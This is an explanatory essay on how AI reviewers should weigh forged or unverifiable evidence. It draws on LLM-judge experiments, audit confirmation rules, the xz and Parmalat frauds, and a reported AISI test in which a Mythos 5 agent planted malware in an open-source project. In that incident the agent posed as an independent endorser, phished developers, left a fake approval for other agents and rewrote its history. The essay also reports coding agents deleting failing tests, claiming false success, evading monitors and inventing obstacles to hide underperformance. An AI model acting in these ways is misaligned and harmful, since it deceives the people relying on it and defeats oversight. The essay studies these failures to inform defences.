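Most shifts were much smaller. The paper reports averages of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the different judges and notices, but its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks average only 0.3 to 2.6. Of the 72 comparisons in those results, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 didn't change.

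Leniency is sometimes correct. Under the threat of withdrawal, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 7.3% of the safe responses in one benchmark, down from 10%, though it also flagged fewer of the plainly dangerous ones (92%, down from 96%).

Consequences can also be a legitimate reason to change a verdict, because they affect how much risk a reviewer should accept, even though they don't affect how likely a response is to be harmful. If approval will put a model in front of millions of people, the reviewer should demand more evidence of safety. The judges did the opposite, so a sensible adjustment to the stakes can't explain their behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had also expected permanent withdrawal to have a larger average effect than retraining, but it didn't. They speculate that training models to be agreeable makes them lenient whenever an evaluation looks important.

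DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Gupta and colleagues searched the 4,560 reasoning texts it produced after reading a notice. They found no sign in any of these texts that the model took the notice into account. They searched only for certain words and phrases, so they could have missed paraphrases. The list also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", so a count of exactly zero across thousands of texts about dangerous material is surprising and may mean that the search missed something.

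### How far should a reviewer move?

How much a reviewer should believe a document it can't check depends on how common good forgeries are. In an invented example, a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and 60% of true claims come with credible documents. Seeing such documents should raise the probability to 77% if only 2% of false claims have equally credible ones, but to only 12% if half of them do. A large shift toward belief can therefore be correct where good forgeries are rare but a serious error where they are common.

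Every claim in MISBELIEF is false and comes with polished evidence, so within the collection the evidence carries no information about whether a claim is true. But a model can't infer this from a single claim. Most news reports that quote experts and cite documents are roughly honest, and a model that learned this in training has reason to raise its rating when it sees such evidence. The hardest claims also describe events that may be missing from a model's training data. Raising the rating of a plain falsehood is harder to defend, because the model often has enough information to reject it.

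MISBELIEF contains no true claims, so it can't show whether a rating of 3.91 is too high. If a model gave true stories with the same kind of support 4.8, it would be distinguishing them fairly well from the false ones, but if it gave them 3.9 too, it would be responding only to polish. Adding true claims with equally polished evidence would show which is happening.

Moon and colleagues placed the comment "correct code" above programs that GPT-4o reviewed. Anyone can write that comment whether or not the program works, so it should have had almost no effect. GPT-4o could also have determined whether each program was correct by working through it. The comment increased its acceptance of wrong programs more than its acceptance of correct ones, so GPT-4o was wrong to be swayed by it.

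Author labels fall somewhere in between. If a judge can't tell which of two medical explanations is right, and the labels are usually honest, it makes sense to favour the expert's. That reasoning hardly applies to short stories, since the judge has read both and a story is no worse because its author is unknown. Yet labels moved judges more on stories than on explanatory answers, by an average of 23 points versus 18 across all kinds of label. Judges may rely more on labels when they have no firm standard of their own, as in many approval decisions.

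The consequence notices allow the simplest test, because they can't be evidence of safety. But a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" depends on both the judge's estimate of how likely harm is and its tolerance for risk. Asking for a probability as well as a verdict would separate the two. If the notice changed the probability, the judge would have made a factual mistake. If it changed only the verdict, the remaining question would be whether the new tolerance for risk was appropriate.

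The most direct way to test whether reviewers update reasonably would be to tell them how common forgery is. Experimenters could tell one group of judges that 1% of the attachments in a queue are forged, and another group that half are. Given the same documents, a reasonable reviewer would approve much less in the second queue, while a gullible one would approve nearly as much as in the first. None of these experiments tried this, although it would be easy to do.

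### Judges that override the reference

A reviewer can also trust its own knowledge too much. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen judges to mark answers against a supplied reference answer. This is normally easy, since the judge only has to check whether the two match. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one to see whether the judges still followed it. In one version, they used an answer taken from another question, which was usually implausible. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on science questions.

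| Judge | With the true reference | With an implausible reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers matched the new reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored about that, and its most common error was rejecting answers that matched the reference. The conflict between the reference and what the judge believed mattered more than the difficulty of the task. When Lee and colleagues used a plausible wrong reference, GPT-4o's score rose to 77.1%. When they used a wrong reference that a judge believed, the judge graded almost as well as usual.

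Judges also followed the reference more closely on questions whose answers change quickly, where their own knowledge is more likely to be out of date. This was still a failure because they were told to mark answers against the reference whatever it was, though it would otherwise be a sensible way to weigh evidence.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any version of this experiment, and it also moved from 1.94 to 3.91 on MISBELIEF. The same tendency to accept supplied text may explain both results. Whether that tendency is a strength depends on the text's purpose. A reference answer sets the standard for the review, so if the retailer's policy requires a 48-hour hold, an AI reviewer should apply that policy even if most companies in its training data use 24 hours. The outage report is only a claim about what happened, and the reviewer should weigh it against all the other information it has.

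A reviewer will believe the outage report if it treats everything in its prompt as a standard, and may overrule the company's policy if it treats everything as testimony. Making the reviewer more or less trusting overall can't fix both errors. It has to distinguish the two kinds of text, even though a forger will try to make testimony look like policy.

Reasoning doesn't solve this reliably either. Qwen3-30B followed the reference much better with reasoning, which fits Qwen-turbo's stronger response to supplied evidence in MISBELIEF. But when Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step on science questions, its accuracy loss from implausible references grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while its loss from plausible ones shrank from 22.0 to 17.8. GPT-4o seems to have relied more on its own knowledge when it reasoned longer about a reference it found absurd.

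### Newer models

The label, code and consequence experiments used judge models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced. The most capable model that Wan and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. AuthorityBench includes models from 2026, but those from OpenAI and Anthropic are small, cheap versions. None of these experiments gave false evidence to the large models of late 2026.

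*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol weigh genuine evidence about biological hypotheses whose outcomes were already known, such as whether a drug increases the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 related results, some relevant and some not, and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true.

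Igoe and colleagues measured how far each result moved a model by the change in its log odds:

*w* = log[*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)] − log[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)],

where *p*₁ is the model's probability before seeing the result and *p*₂ its probability afterwards. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model in effect gave the result. They then compared these shifts with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, and summarised the comparison as a slope, *β*. If *β* is 1, the shifts are the right size on average. If it is below 1, the model overreacts, and multiplying each shift by *β* would correct it on average.

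Every model had a *β* below 1. A small Qwen3 model answering without reasoning had the lowest, 0.13, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between 0.13 and 0.89. Suppose a model moves from 50% to 80% after reading one result, which multiplies the odds by 4. If its *β* is 0.5, it should on average only have doubled the odds, reaching 67%. If its *β* is 0.13, it should have reached about 55%.

Both frontier models could tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones. Given a random pair of hypotheses, one true and one false, Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But by a standard score, their probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 also gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements that experts considered more relevant. An AI reviewer with the same bias might give more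 weight to a general account of last month's outage than to the logs from the day it happened.

Training can prevent this overreaction. Igoe and colleagues trained the version of Qwen3 with a *β* of 0.89 on tens of thousands of hypotheses with known outcomes, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. Training a payout reviewer the same way would require a large set of past requests that someone had investigated thoroughly enough to know which attachments were false.

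Greater capability may help in one respect. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But consistency among a model's own probabilities is itself a form of coherence. A model that assumes forgery almost never happens can follow the theorem perfectly and still trust the outage report far too much.

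All the evidence Igoe and colleagues used was genuine. If some of it could have been forged, the correct shifts would have been even smaller. Biology experiments differ greatly from payment controls, but if the same overreaction occurs in both, an AI reviewer would give the outage report too much weight even if the reviewer were certain that the report was genuine.

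## False identities and invented approvals

Dana's note gives the payout reviewer a reason to rely on her judgment. If she really has looked at the change and sees no problem with it, that is good evidence that the change is safe, because she probably knows the payout service better than the reviewer does.

### What an endorsement reports

An endorsement deserves this kind of weight when three things are true:

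1. The endorser exists and gave the endorsement.
2. The endorser is separate from the author, meaning that they could have refused and didn't rely on the author for the facts.
3. The endorser checked this particular change and was competent to do so.

A forger can attribute an endorsement to a real person or an invented one. Using a real colleague's name is risky because the reviewer can call her to check. An invented colleague can't deny the endorsement, but an unknown name carries little authority inside a company. Unknown names are normal in open-source projects, where anyone may propose changes and contributors seldom meet. An agent can also simply report that a real colleague agreed, as coding agents sometimes do in everyday work.

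Separation fails most obviously when one person runs two accounts, but it can also fail without any forgery. If Dana read only the agent's summary of last month's outage, her approval depends on the agent's honesty, so her opinion gives the reviewer little beyond the agent's own.

The check may be missing even when Dana is a real, separate person who wrote the note. She may have approved the request between meetings without opening it. Or she may have approved switching the hold off for an hour, and the agent then changed the request to last until Monday.

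Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colleague who really checks changes approves 95% of safe ones and 20% of harmful ones. An approval is then 4.75 times as likely for a safe change as for a harmful one. Now suppose some changes come with an approval but were never checked, and the reviewer sees the same note either way. If this is true of 10% of safe changes and 10% of harmful ones, the ratio falls to 3.4, which is still useful. But people with harmful requests have more reason to invent an approval or to find a colleague who won't look. If it is true of 10% of safe changes and 70% of harmful ones, the ratio falls to 1.3.

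### The AISI incident

In July 2026, an AI agent trying to get harmful code into real software invented an endorser who met none of the three conditions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, was testing how well AI agents can break into computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models on two simulated networks, where the agents had to solve challenges without human help, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

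The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding describes how a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional network and found a real project unrelated to AISI. The agent decided that if it got its own code into that project, an automatic update would carry the code into the simulated network. This reasoning was "wrong at every link", according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

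The project was a network scanner called myNetwork. The agent used an account named miraholt31 to open a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. The proposal contained hidden malware along with a working bug fix, which gave the maintainer a legitimate reason to want it.

An outsider noticed the malware. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to. He posted a public warning, and the agent replied that nothing in its code downloaded or executed anything. Then a second account joined the discussion as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the software. "Brandt" said she had reviewed the code and saw no malware.

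The agent controlled that account too. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, excerpted in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would seem independent. The first account then thanked the second for "the independent verification".

The agent also privately emailed two developers under made-up names and sent five file transfers. Two of the transfers carried malware, and the rest urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them. The agent also posted a fake message from an automated system for the next AI agent to find. The message said that the pull request had already been approved and was waiting to be merged. An AI assistant that treated this as a record of a decision would have concluded that the pull request no longer needed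 approval.

After the warning, the agent rewrote the history of its code, edited earlier posts and changed its explanation. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it claimed that the malicious code was left over from private testing. It had earlier denied that the code did anything malicious, but readers could notice the contradiction only if they had seen the earlier statement or someone had kept a copy. Reuters checked Demir's account against archived messages and emails from the time.

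A reader counting opinions in the discussion would have found two users against one. Because the agent wrote both comments, the second added almost no evidence, just as extra confirmations from one author add almost none. The apparent signs of independence (a different name, a different country, a gap of a few minutes, a polite thank-you) took the agent almost no effort to produce. Gooding makes a similar point about the wider review process, where an agent can generate the contributor history and community feedback that maintainers use to judge a contribution.

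Two accounts may not be independent even if they have different controllers. In other runs, agents discovered each other through GitHub, which hosts myNetwork and many other projects. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that they shared login credentials and left each other operating instructions. If one of them had endorsed another's code, a maintainer could have confirmed that two different agents were involved and still been wrong to treat them as independent. An account's history also can't be attributed to a single agent if several can take it over. When GitHub suspended one shared account, a Mythos 5 agent appealed while posing as a human.

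### What stopped the agent

Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". But he stood by his warning after running suspicious code in an isolated environment and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion. The maintainer agreed that the pull request contained malware and closed it "for security reasons".

Neither result depended on finding out who Lena Brandt was. Demir believed he was arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. He could reject the endorsement because he had the code and could check the claim about it.

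Gooding reports that running the code briefly gave the agent control inside Demir's isolated test environment, although it didn't escape or obtain any credentials. If Demir had run the same code directly on his own computer, checking the endorsement could have given the agent access to that computer.

AISI discovered the activity separately on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI says it has found no resulting real-world harm, but that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. If Demir had picked another project that week, the maintainer would have had a working bug fix, some persuasive emails and no public warning. The maintainer might still have found the malware by reading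 the code closely, but nobody can tell from this incident.

### How much the incident shows

AISI had made the test unusually permissive. Besides opening the internet and removing the filters, it hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and no monitor could block an action as it happened. Some prompts also contained errors. Gooding reports that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt mistakenly ruled out the intended entry point to the network, so the task looked impossible by legitimate means. AISI thinks such tasks may push models towards breaking rules, but it also found agents acting this way when they had the instructions they needed, so the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

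Schneier (2026) read the prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several companies keep choosing unauthorised routes when these look useful.

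Schneier and Mitchell make a good case about who deserves the blame, but their reading is less reassuring for a reviewer. The maintainer of myNetwork hadn't written the prompt and faced the same false endorsement whether or not the agent had exploited a loophole. An employer's instructions will have loopholes too, since few companies think to tell a maintenance agent not to invent colleagues.

The incident is a poor guide to how often agents do this. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). But The Hacker News notes that AISI didn't establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and most of the 19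 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

This behaviour may be less common outside hacking tests. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that models learn separate habits for separate kinds of task, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). A model that recognises a hacking challenge may fall back on habits from training in which only solving the challenge earned a reward. If Schulman is right, the payout agent might never behave like this while maintaining a payments service, but it could start to if a task came to resemble a hacking challenge. The behaviour isn't confined to one model. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software to reach the people who use it, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

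In August AISI said the evidence was mixed on what the agent believed. The agent's reasoning sometimes suggested that it knew it was acting in the real world, and sometimes that it thought its targets were part of the exercise. The investigators were working from summaries of that reasoning written by a smaller model. The Record reports that the smaller model at one point refused to continue, saying it would not help with social engineering.

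In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

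This weakens the excuse that the agent had made an honest mistake about its surroundings. If a model answers correctly when asked, but reasons its way to a more convenient answer when it has a goal, it has the information it needs. Mythos 5 may not have knowingly lied to itself, since a direct question may prompt more careful thought than a long task does. Either way, the phrase "this is only a simulation" can appear without good evidence in the reasoning that someone reads to decide whether an agent's action was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has reasoned that nothing was real.

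AISI also said in August that it planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose scope was still undecided.

### The xz backdoor

Human attackers have used invented identities much more patiently. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin, who maintained it in his spare time, had fallen behind. In 2022 several accounts with little history elsewhere complained about the slow progress and pressed him to let someone else help run the project. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that could have given the attackers control of affected machines.

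Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many investigators suspect the accounts pressuring Collin belonged to the same operation, but this remains unproven.

In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer named Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and found the backdoor. He had not suspected Jia Tan before he investigated the delay.

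The AISI agent needed Lena Brandt to say something false about the code, but the accounts that pressed Collin didn't have to vouch for any code. Their complaint that the project was moving slowly was fair, and adding a maintainer was a sensible remedy. But the accounts seem to have posed as several unconnected users who had each reached that view, and checking only whether the complaints were accurate would not have revealed this.

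Jia Tan's record was also largely real, because the identity had contributed useful work for two years. People reasonably give more trust to a contributor like that, just as the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues trusted an assistant that had been right four times. But through that trust, Jia Tan eventually gained the power to publish releases. From then on, the same person could write and approve a change, so users could no longer assume that someone else had checked an official release.

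A long record is evidence of good faith partly because it is hard to fake. An article reposted on longform.social notes that trust normally builds slowly, which gives projects some protection, and that Jia Tan needed years to earn it. The article also quotes the security company Socket, which warned that AI agents can now gain trust quickly and turn it into influence or money. Socket was discussing Kai Gritun, an AI agent whose harmless contributions had passed human review. If an agent can do two years of useful work in a few weeks across many projects, a dishonest contributor can build the same record with much less effort, and maintainers should give it less weight.

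In both attacks, people found the problem by examining what the software did. This doesn't show that doubts about identity are useless, because the attacks most likely to become public are those that pass the identity check and then fail for some other reason. When an invented contributor succeeds completely, nobody finds out, and when a maintainer turns away a stranger who seems suspicious, there is usually no attack to report.

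### When the user invents the role

People can also lie to an AI about who they are. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used Claude in a campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were doing defensive testing.

Claude had less information than Demir did for judging a cover story. Owners hire security testers to break into their systems, so an honest tester and an attacker may need the same help, and both can type the same description of their job.

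Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of the people who ask an AI for help testing a network are honest. If 60% of the honest ones mention their employer and their authorization, while 90% of attackers do, then a user who mentions both is 93% likely to be honest. The claim slightly lowers the probability from 95%, because attackers have more reason to make it. The AI might still be right to help with a low-risk request, but the stated role would be no reason to help with something more dangerous.

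A company can learn more about a user than its model can learn from a conversation. For example, it can check an organisation's identity before granting access, using evidence from outside the text that the user controls. The Hacker News describes Mythos 5 as a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. An identity check does not stop someone from misusing a model through a stolen account, or a dishonest employee at a real security company from misusing their access.

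Even a genuine role doesn't prove that an action is authorized. AISI was a government institute doing security research, and it had Anthropic's cooperation, so it would have passed any identity check. But the developers whom Mythos 5 targeted had never agreed to take part in a test, and AISI's role didn't entitle it to consent for them.

Whether an AI should help attack a particular system depends on whether the system's owner agreed, and to what. A user's job title is only indirect evidence of this. A written agreement naming the system would be better, provided someone could confirm it with the owner using contact details that didn't come from the user. The model may be unable to do this itself, but it can decline the dangerous part of the work until a person has. Most honest testers should be able to show permission, since they usually get it before they start.

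## Provenance, logs and other records

A security tester can support a claim of permission with a signed agreement, and the payout agent can support its request with a log. Such a record is usually better evidence than the requester's word, because it may be older than the request and come from someone with no stake in it. Whether it has these advantages depends on its *provenance*, meaning where it came from and who has held or changed it since.

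### Four questions about a record

Suppose the payout agent's account of last month's outage includes a link to an incident report under the on-call engineer's name. A reviewer who opens the report can ask four questions:

1. Has anyone altered it?
2. Who wrote it?
3. Could the writer have known what happened?
4. Is it true?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the next. The edit history may show that nobody has changed the report since it first appeared, but the agent could have filed it under the engineer's name. If the engineer did write it, she may have come on shift after payouts resumed and taken the cause from the agent's summary. Even if she watched the checking step freeze, she could have lied about the cause to hide her own mistake.

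A failed check is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the report is false. Someone may have altered the report to correct the time of the outage.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 incident reports are false. Ten of these were true until someone altered them, twenty came from people using someone else's name, thirty from people who didn't know what had happened, and forty are lies by people who did know. A perfect test for alteration would lower the share of false reports from 10% to 9.1%. Adding a perfect test of authorship would lower it to 7.2%, and adding a perfect test of whether the writer could have known what happened would lower it to 4.3%. The forty lies would pass all three tests. If the people who altered the ten reports had known about the test for alteration, they could have filed false reports from the start, and the test would have caught nobody.

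### John Drewe's catalogues

Art dealers judge a painting partly by its paperwork, such as old bills of sale and exhibition catalogues. *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century* (Bailey, 1999) describes how John Drewe exploited this. In 1986 Drewe noticed a magazine advertisement in which the painter John Myatt offered "genuine fakes" for £150. Over the following years Drewe probably sold about 200 of Myatt's pictures as works by Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists.

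Myatt used household paint, and Houghton (2003) says in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* that his pictures weren't even good forgeries. They sold because of their documents. Drewe forged letters and bills of sale, and he also planted false records in archives where buyers might look. At the Tate, a national art museum in London, he inserted a photograph of a fake Giacometti into an album of works that a London gallery had handled in the 1950s. He also replaced at least two exhibition catalogues in the Tate's library, and at least one in the National Art Library, with forgeries that listed Myatt's paintings. Buyers expect a seller's own papers to favour the seller, but they had no reason to expect a museum's records to do so.

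Houghton, who ran the Tate's library and archive, explains that archivists guard mainly against people taking things out and don't usually watch for people putting things in. A member of staff sat a few feet from at most five readers, so Houghton found it baffling that Drewe had managed to add anything. Drewe had also given the Tate £20,000 to help catalogue the archive. Houghton thinks he wanted special status there and wanted the staff to make useful documents available to him sooner.

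One Nicholson expert doubted that a painting was genuine, then saw its paperwork and said he must be mistaken. He was competent to judge the painting, but he deferred to records whose origin he hadn't checked.

Nobody had altered the forged catalogues since Drewe put them on the shelves, and a librarian could truthfully confirm that the library held them. But the galleries named on the covers hadn't printed them, so the librarian's confirmation would have been nearly useless as evidence that they were genuine. The same was true when experts honestly matched the Hitler diaries to samples by the same forger.

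The Tate's archivist grew suspicious when she had to check photocopies against originals in the archive and couldn't find the originals. Misfiling or theft seemed most likely at first, but she later began to suspect that the originals had never existed. Her reports produced no results at the time because no concrete evidence connected Drewe with the forgeries.

The National Art Library unknowingly had stronger evidence. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) explains that the library owned two copies of one catalogue, and Drewe had replaced only one. The genuine copy listed a single Giacometti and had no pictures, while the forgery listed three and included a picture of one of Myatt's fakes. Drewe hadn't known about the second copy, so comparing the two exposed the swap.

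The payout service's log would have the same weakness as the Tate's archive if the retailer strictly limited who could delete entries but let many programs add them.

### Parmalat's bank letter

Drewe forged records that buyers might go and find. At the Italian dairy company Parmalat, the forgery was a reply to an auditor's question.

Parmalat reported that at the end of 2002 its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, held €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York, but the account didn't exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2003) alleged in its complaint against Parmalat that Bonlat's auditors had certified its financial statements based on a forged confirmation.

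American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* says that the auditing firm, Grant Thornton, reportedly prepared a letter asking Bank of America to verify the accounts, but it is unclear whether the auditors sent it or let Bonlat send it. The bank says it never received the letter. Three months later, a reply appeared on the bank's stationery, listing three accounts worth about $4.7 billion in total. It carried the signature of a real employee at the New York office, who said she had never signed it.

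The forger attributed the letter to a bank employee in that office, who could have known what the accounts held and had no obvious reason to lie about them. This made the letter convincing, but it didn't show that she had written it.

The auditors could have found out at any time by asking the bank themselves. They asked in December 2003, when the Italian market regulator pressed them to. The bank replied with a three-line fax, according to Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures*. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports that the bank wrote that it had no current account relationship with Bonlat and that the earlier letter was false. Parmalat filed for bankruptcy before the end of the month.

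An incoherent story can survive if readers are willing to supply the missing explanation, as happened with Parmalat a year earlier. Ferrarini and Giudici (2005), in *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement*, recount that a Merrill Lynch analyst asked in December 2002 why the company kept borrowing when its cash kept growing. The analyst calculated that Parmalat was losing money by holding so much debt and cash at once, and advised investors to sell. Other analysts accepted the strategy, and one defended it on tax grounds. Of the analysts who posted reports on the Italian Stock Exchange's website over the next eleven months, only Merrill Lynch's recommended selling.

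An earlier query to the bank might not have ended the fraud. Ferrarini and Giudici report allegations that two of Grant Thornton's Italian partners knew about the fraud and had suggested setting up Bonlat to hide it from a new main auditor. Contacting the bank directly can expose a fraud only if the auditor isn't helping to hide it.

### How auditors control a confirmation

Auditors had a remedy for forged replies long before Parmalat collapsed. In 1939, the American accounting profession began requiring auditors to confirm customers' debts directly with the customers. The PCAOB (2023), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, traces this requirement to a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, where the auditors had missed invented stock and invented customer debts.

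That rule didn't cover cash. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Consideration of Concept Release on Possible Revisions*, a board member cited Parmalat among the frauds that showed the need for an effective confirmation process, and noted that auditors still had to confirm only the money customers owed. The PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Auditors must now either confirm cash held by a third party or get equally reliable evidence by looking directly at the third party's information.

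The central rule is that the auditor chooses what to confirm, then sends the request and receives the reply without either passing through the company under audit. The request goes to the person who can confirm the information. The table applies this and some related rules to the payout request.

| What the auditor does | What the payout reviewer could do |
|---|---|
| Sends the request and receives the reply directly | Write to Dana without going through the agent |
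| Checks that the address is right | Take Dana's address from the staff directory, not from the request |
| Chooses someone who knows the facts, and considers their motives | Ask Dana what she approved, but ask the database team why the checks timed out |
| Treats a reply sent to anyone else as no reply until it comes directly | Ignore an answer that the agent passes on |
| Avoids an intermediary whose controls the company can override | Avoid a ticket system that the agent administers |
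| Looks up the information at its source if confirmation fails | Query the log store with the reviewer's own login |

The PCAOB also recognises that the form of the question matters. An auditor can state a balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave the balance blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may produce more reliable evidence, though fewer people reply because it takes more effort. Similarly, Dana may say yes if the reviewer asks whether she approved switching off the hold, because she remembers approving an hour's interruption. If the reviewer instead asks what she approved and when it ends, her answer will show that she approved only an hour.

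Companies often announce a change and proceed if nobody objects. The equivalent in auditing is a negative confirmation, which isn't sufficient evidence on its own under AS 2310. Someone might stay silent because they agree, because they are on holiday, or because the announcement went to the wrong address.

The PCAOB treats a purely oral reply as no reply, so phoning Dana would not meet its standard. An auditor needs evidence that others can inspect later, but a payout reviewer mainly needs to make the right decision on Friday afternoon. A call would probably be enough for that, and Dana could follow it with a written answer from her own account.

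These rules help to establish that Dana wrote the answer, that nobody changed it on the way, and that she was in a position to know, but they don't establish that she told the truth. If Dana is the employee who replaced the supplier's bank details, the reviewer will receive an authentic message from her confirming a fraudulent request.

Some auditors also fail to keep control of requests and replies. The standard that took effect in 1992 already required this, yet in 2023 the PCAOB was still reporting enforcement cases against auditors who hadn't done it. Software could send such requests more reliably than a busy auditor, but Dana would still have to answer them. If she received one for every routine change, she would probably start approving them without reading, as the testers did with Anthropic's permission prompts. It makes more sense to save the procedure for changes that could do serious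 damage.

### When the agent writes the record

A bank is separate from its customer, but an AI agent often does the work and also writes the only convenient account of it. Zhang (2026) reports in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* how often such accounts are badly misleading. Zhang's team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

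They looked for *overselling*, which means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening the monitoring or review of the work without the user's permission. A language model judged each session using detailed written criteria. It counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

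| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Transluce reports a rate of around 2% for each behaviour, but that covers only the public collection. The rate across both collections is about 1%. The gap between the collections is too large for either figure to be a safe guide to what another company would find. Transluce also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

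One agent was supposed to convert a set of software tests. It couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted that test, then wrote in its summary that the tests had been converted, with a green tick. The agent had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, so someone reading the whole session could discover it, but someone reading only the summary would think the job was finished. In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, a more ordinary version of the endorsement that the agent in the AISI incident invented.

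The true rate could be higher. Zhang's team worked especially hard to avoid false accusations in severe cases, so the judge may have missed some real cases. The judge could also detect a false statement only if something else in the session contradicted it, so an agent whose false account matched the rest of the transcript would have looked honest.

A false excuse for failure can be harder to detect than a false claim of success, because a reviewer can check a claim of success by testing whether the finished work exists. Suppose an agent doing its best can finish 30% of a set of difficult coding tasks. An equally capable agent gives up early on some of them, finishes only 20%, and invents an obstacle to explain each task it gave up on.

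OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, and the figures suggest why it is hard to spot. The model left about 90% of items unfinished in one condition and 84% in the other, so a single unfinished item is little evidence that it was holding back. The pattern becomes visible across many matched tasks, but in any one session a reviewer would see a plausible report of a difficult problem. The report would be unaltered and clearly written by the model, which would know better than anyone whether the obstacle was real.

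A reviewer can compare an agent's report with a record made by another system, but an agent with enough access can alter the traces of its own actions. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes for METR that today's systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. This is encouraging, but the incidents he considered would not include any that left no evidence.

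Rein concludes that reviewers should treat everything an agent produces, including its reasoning, as untrusted, and that companies should protect the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure. For the retailer, this would mean running the recorder under an account that the payout agent can't control, so that the agent can't edit old entries or turn off the recording. The display needs protection too, because an accurate recording doesn't help if the reviewer's screen shows something else.

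Someone also has to act on what the recorder captures. In an OpenAI incident that Rein links to, an automatic monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

### Logs that show tampering

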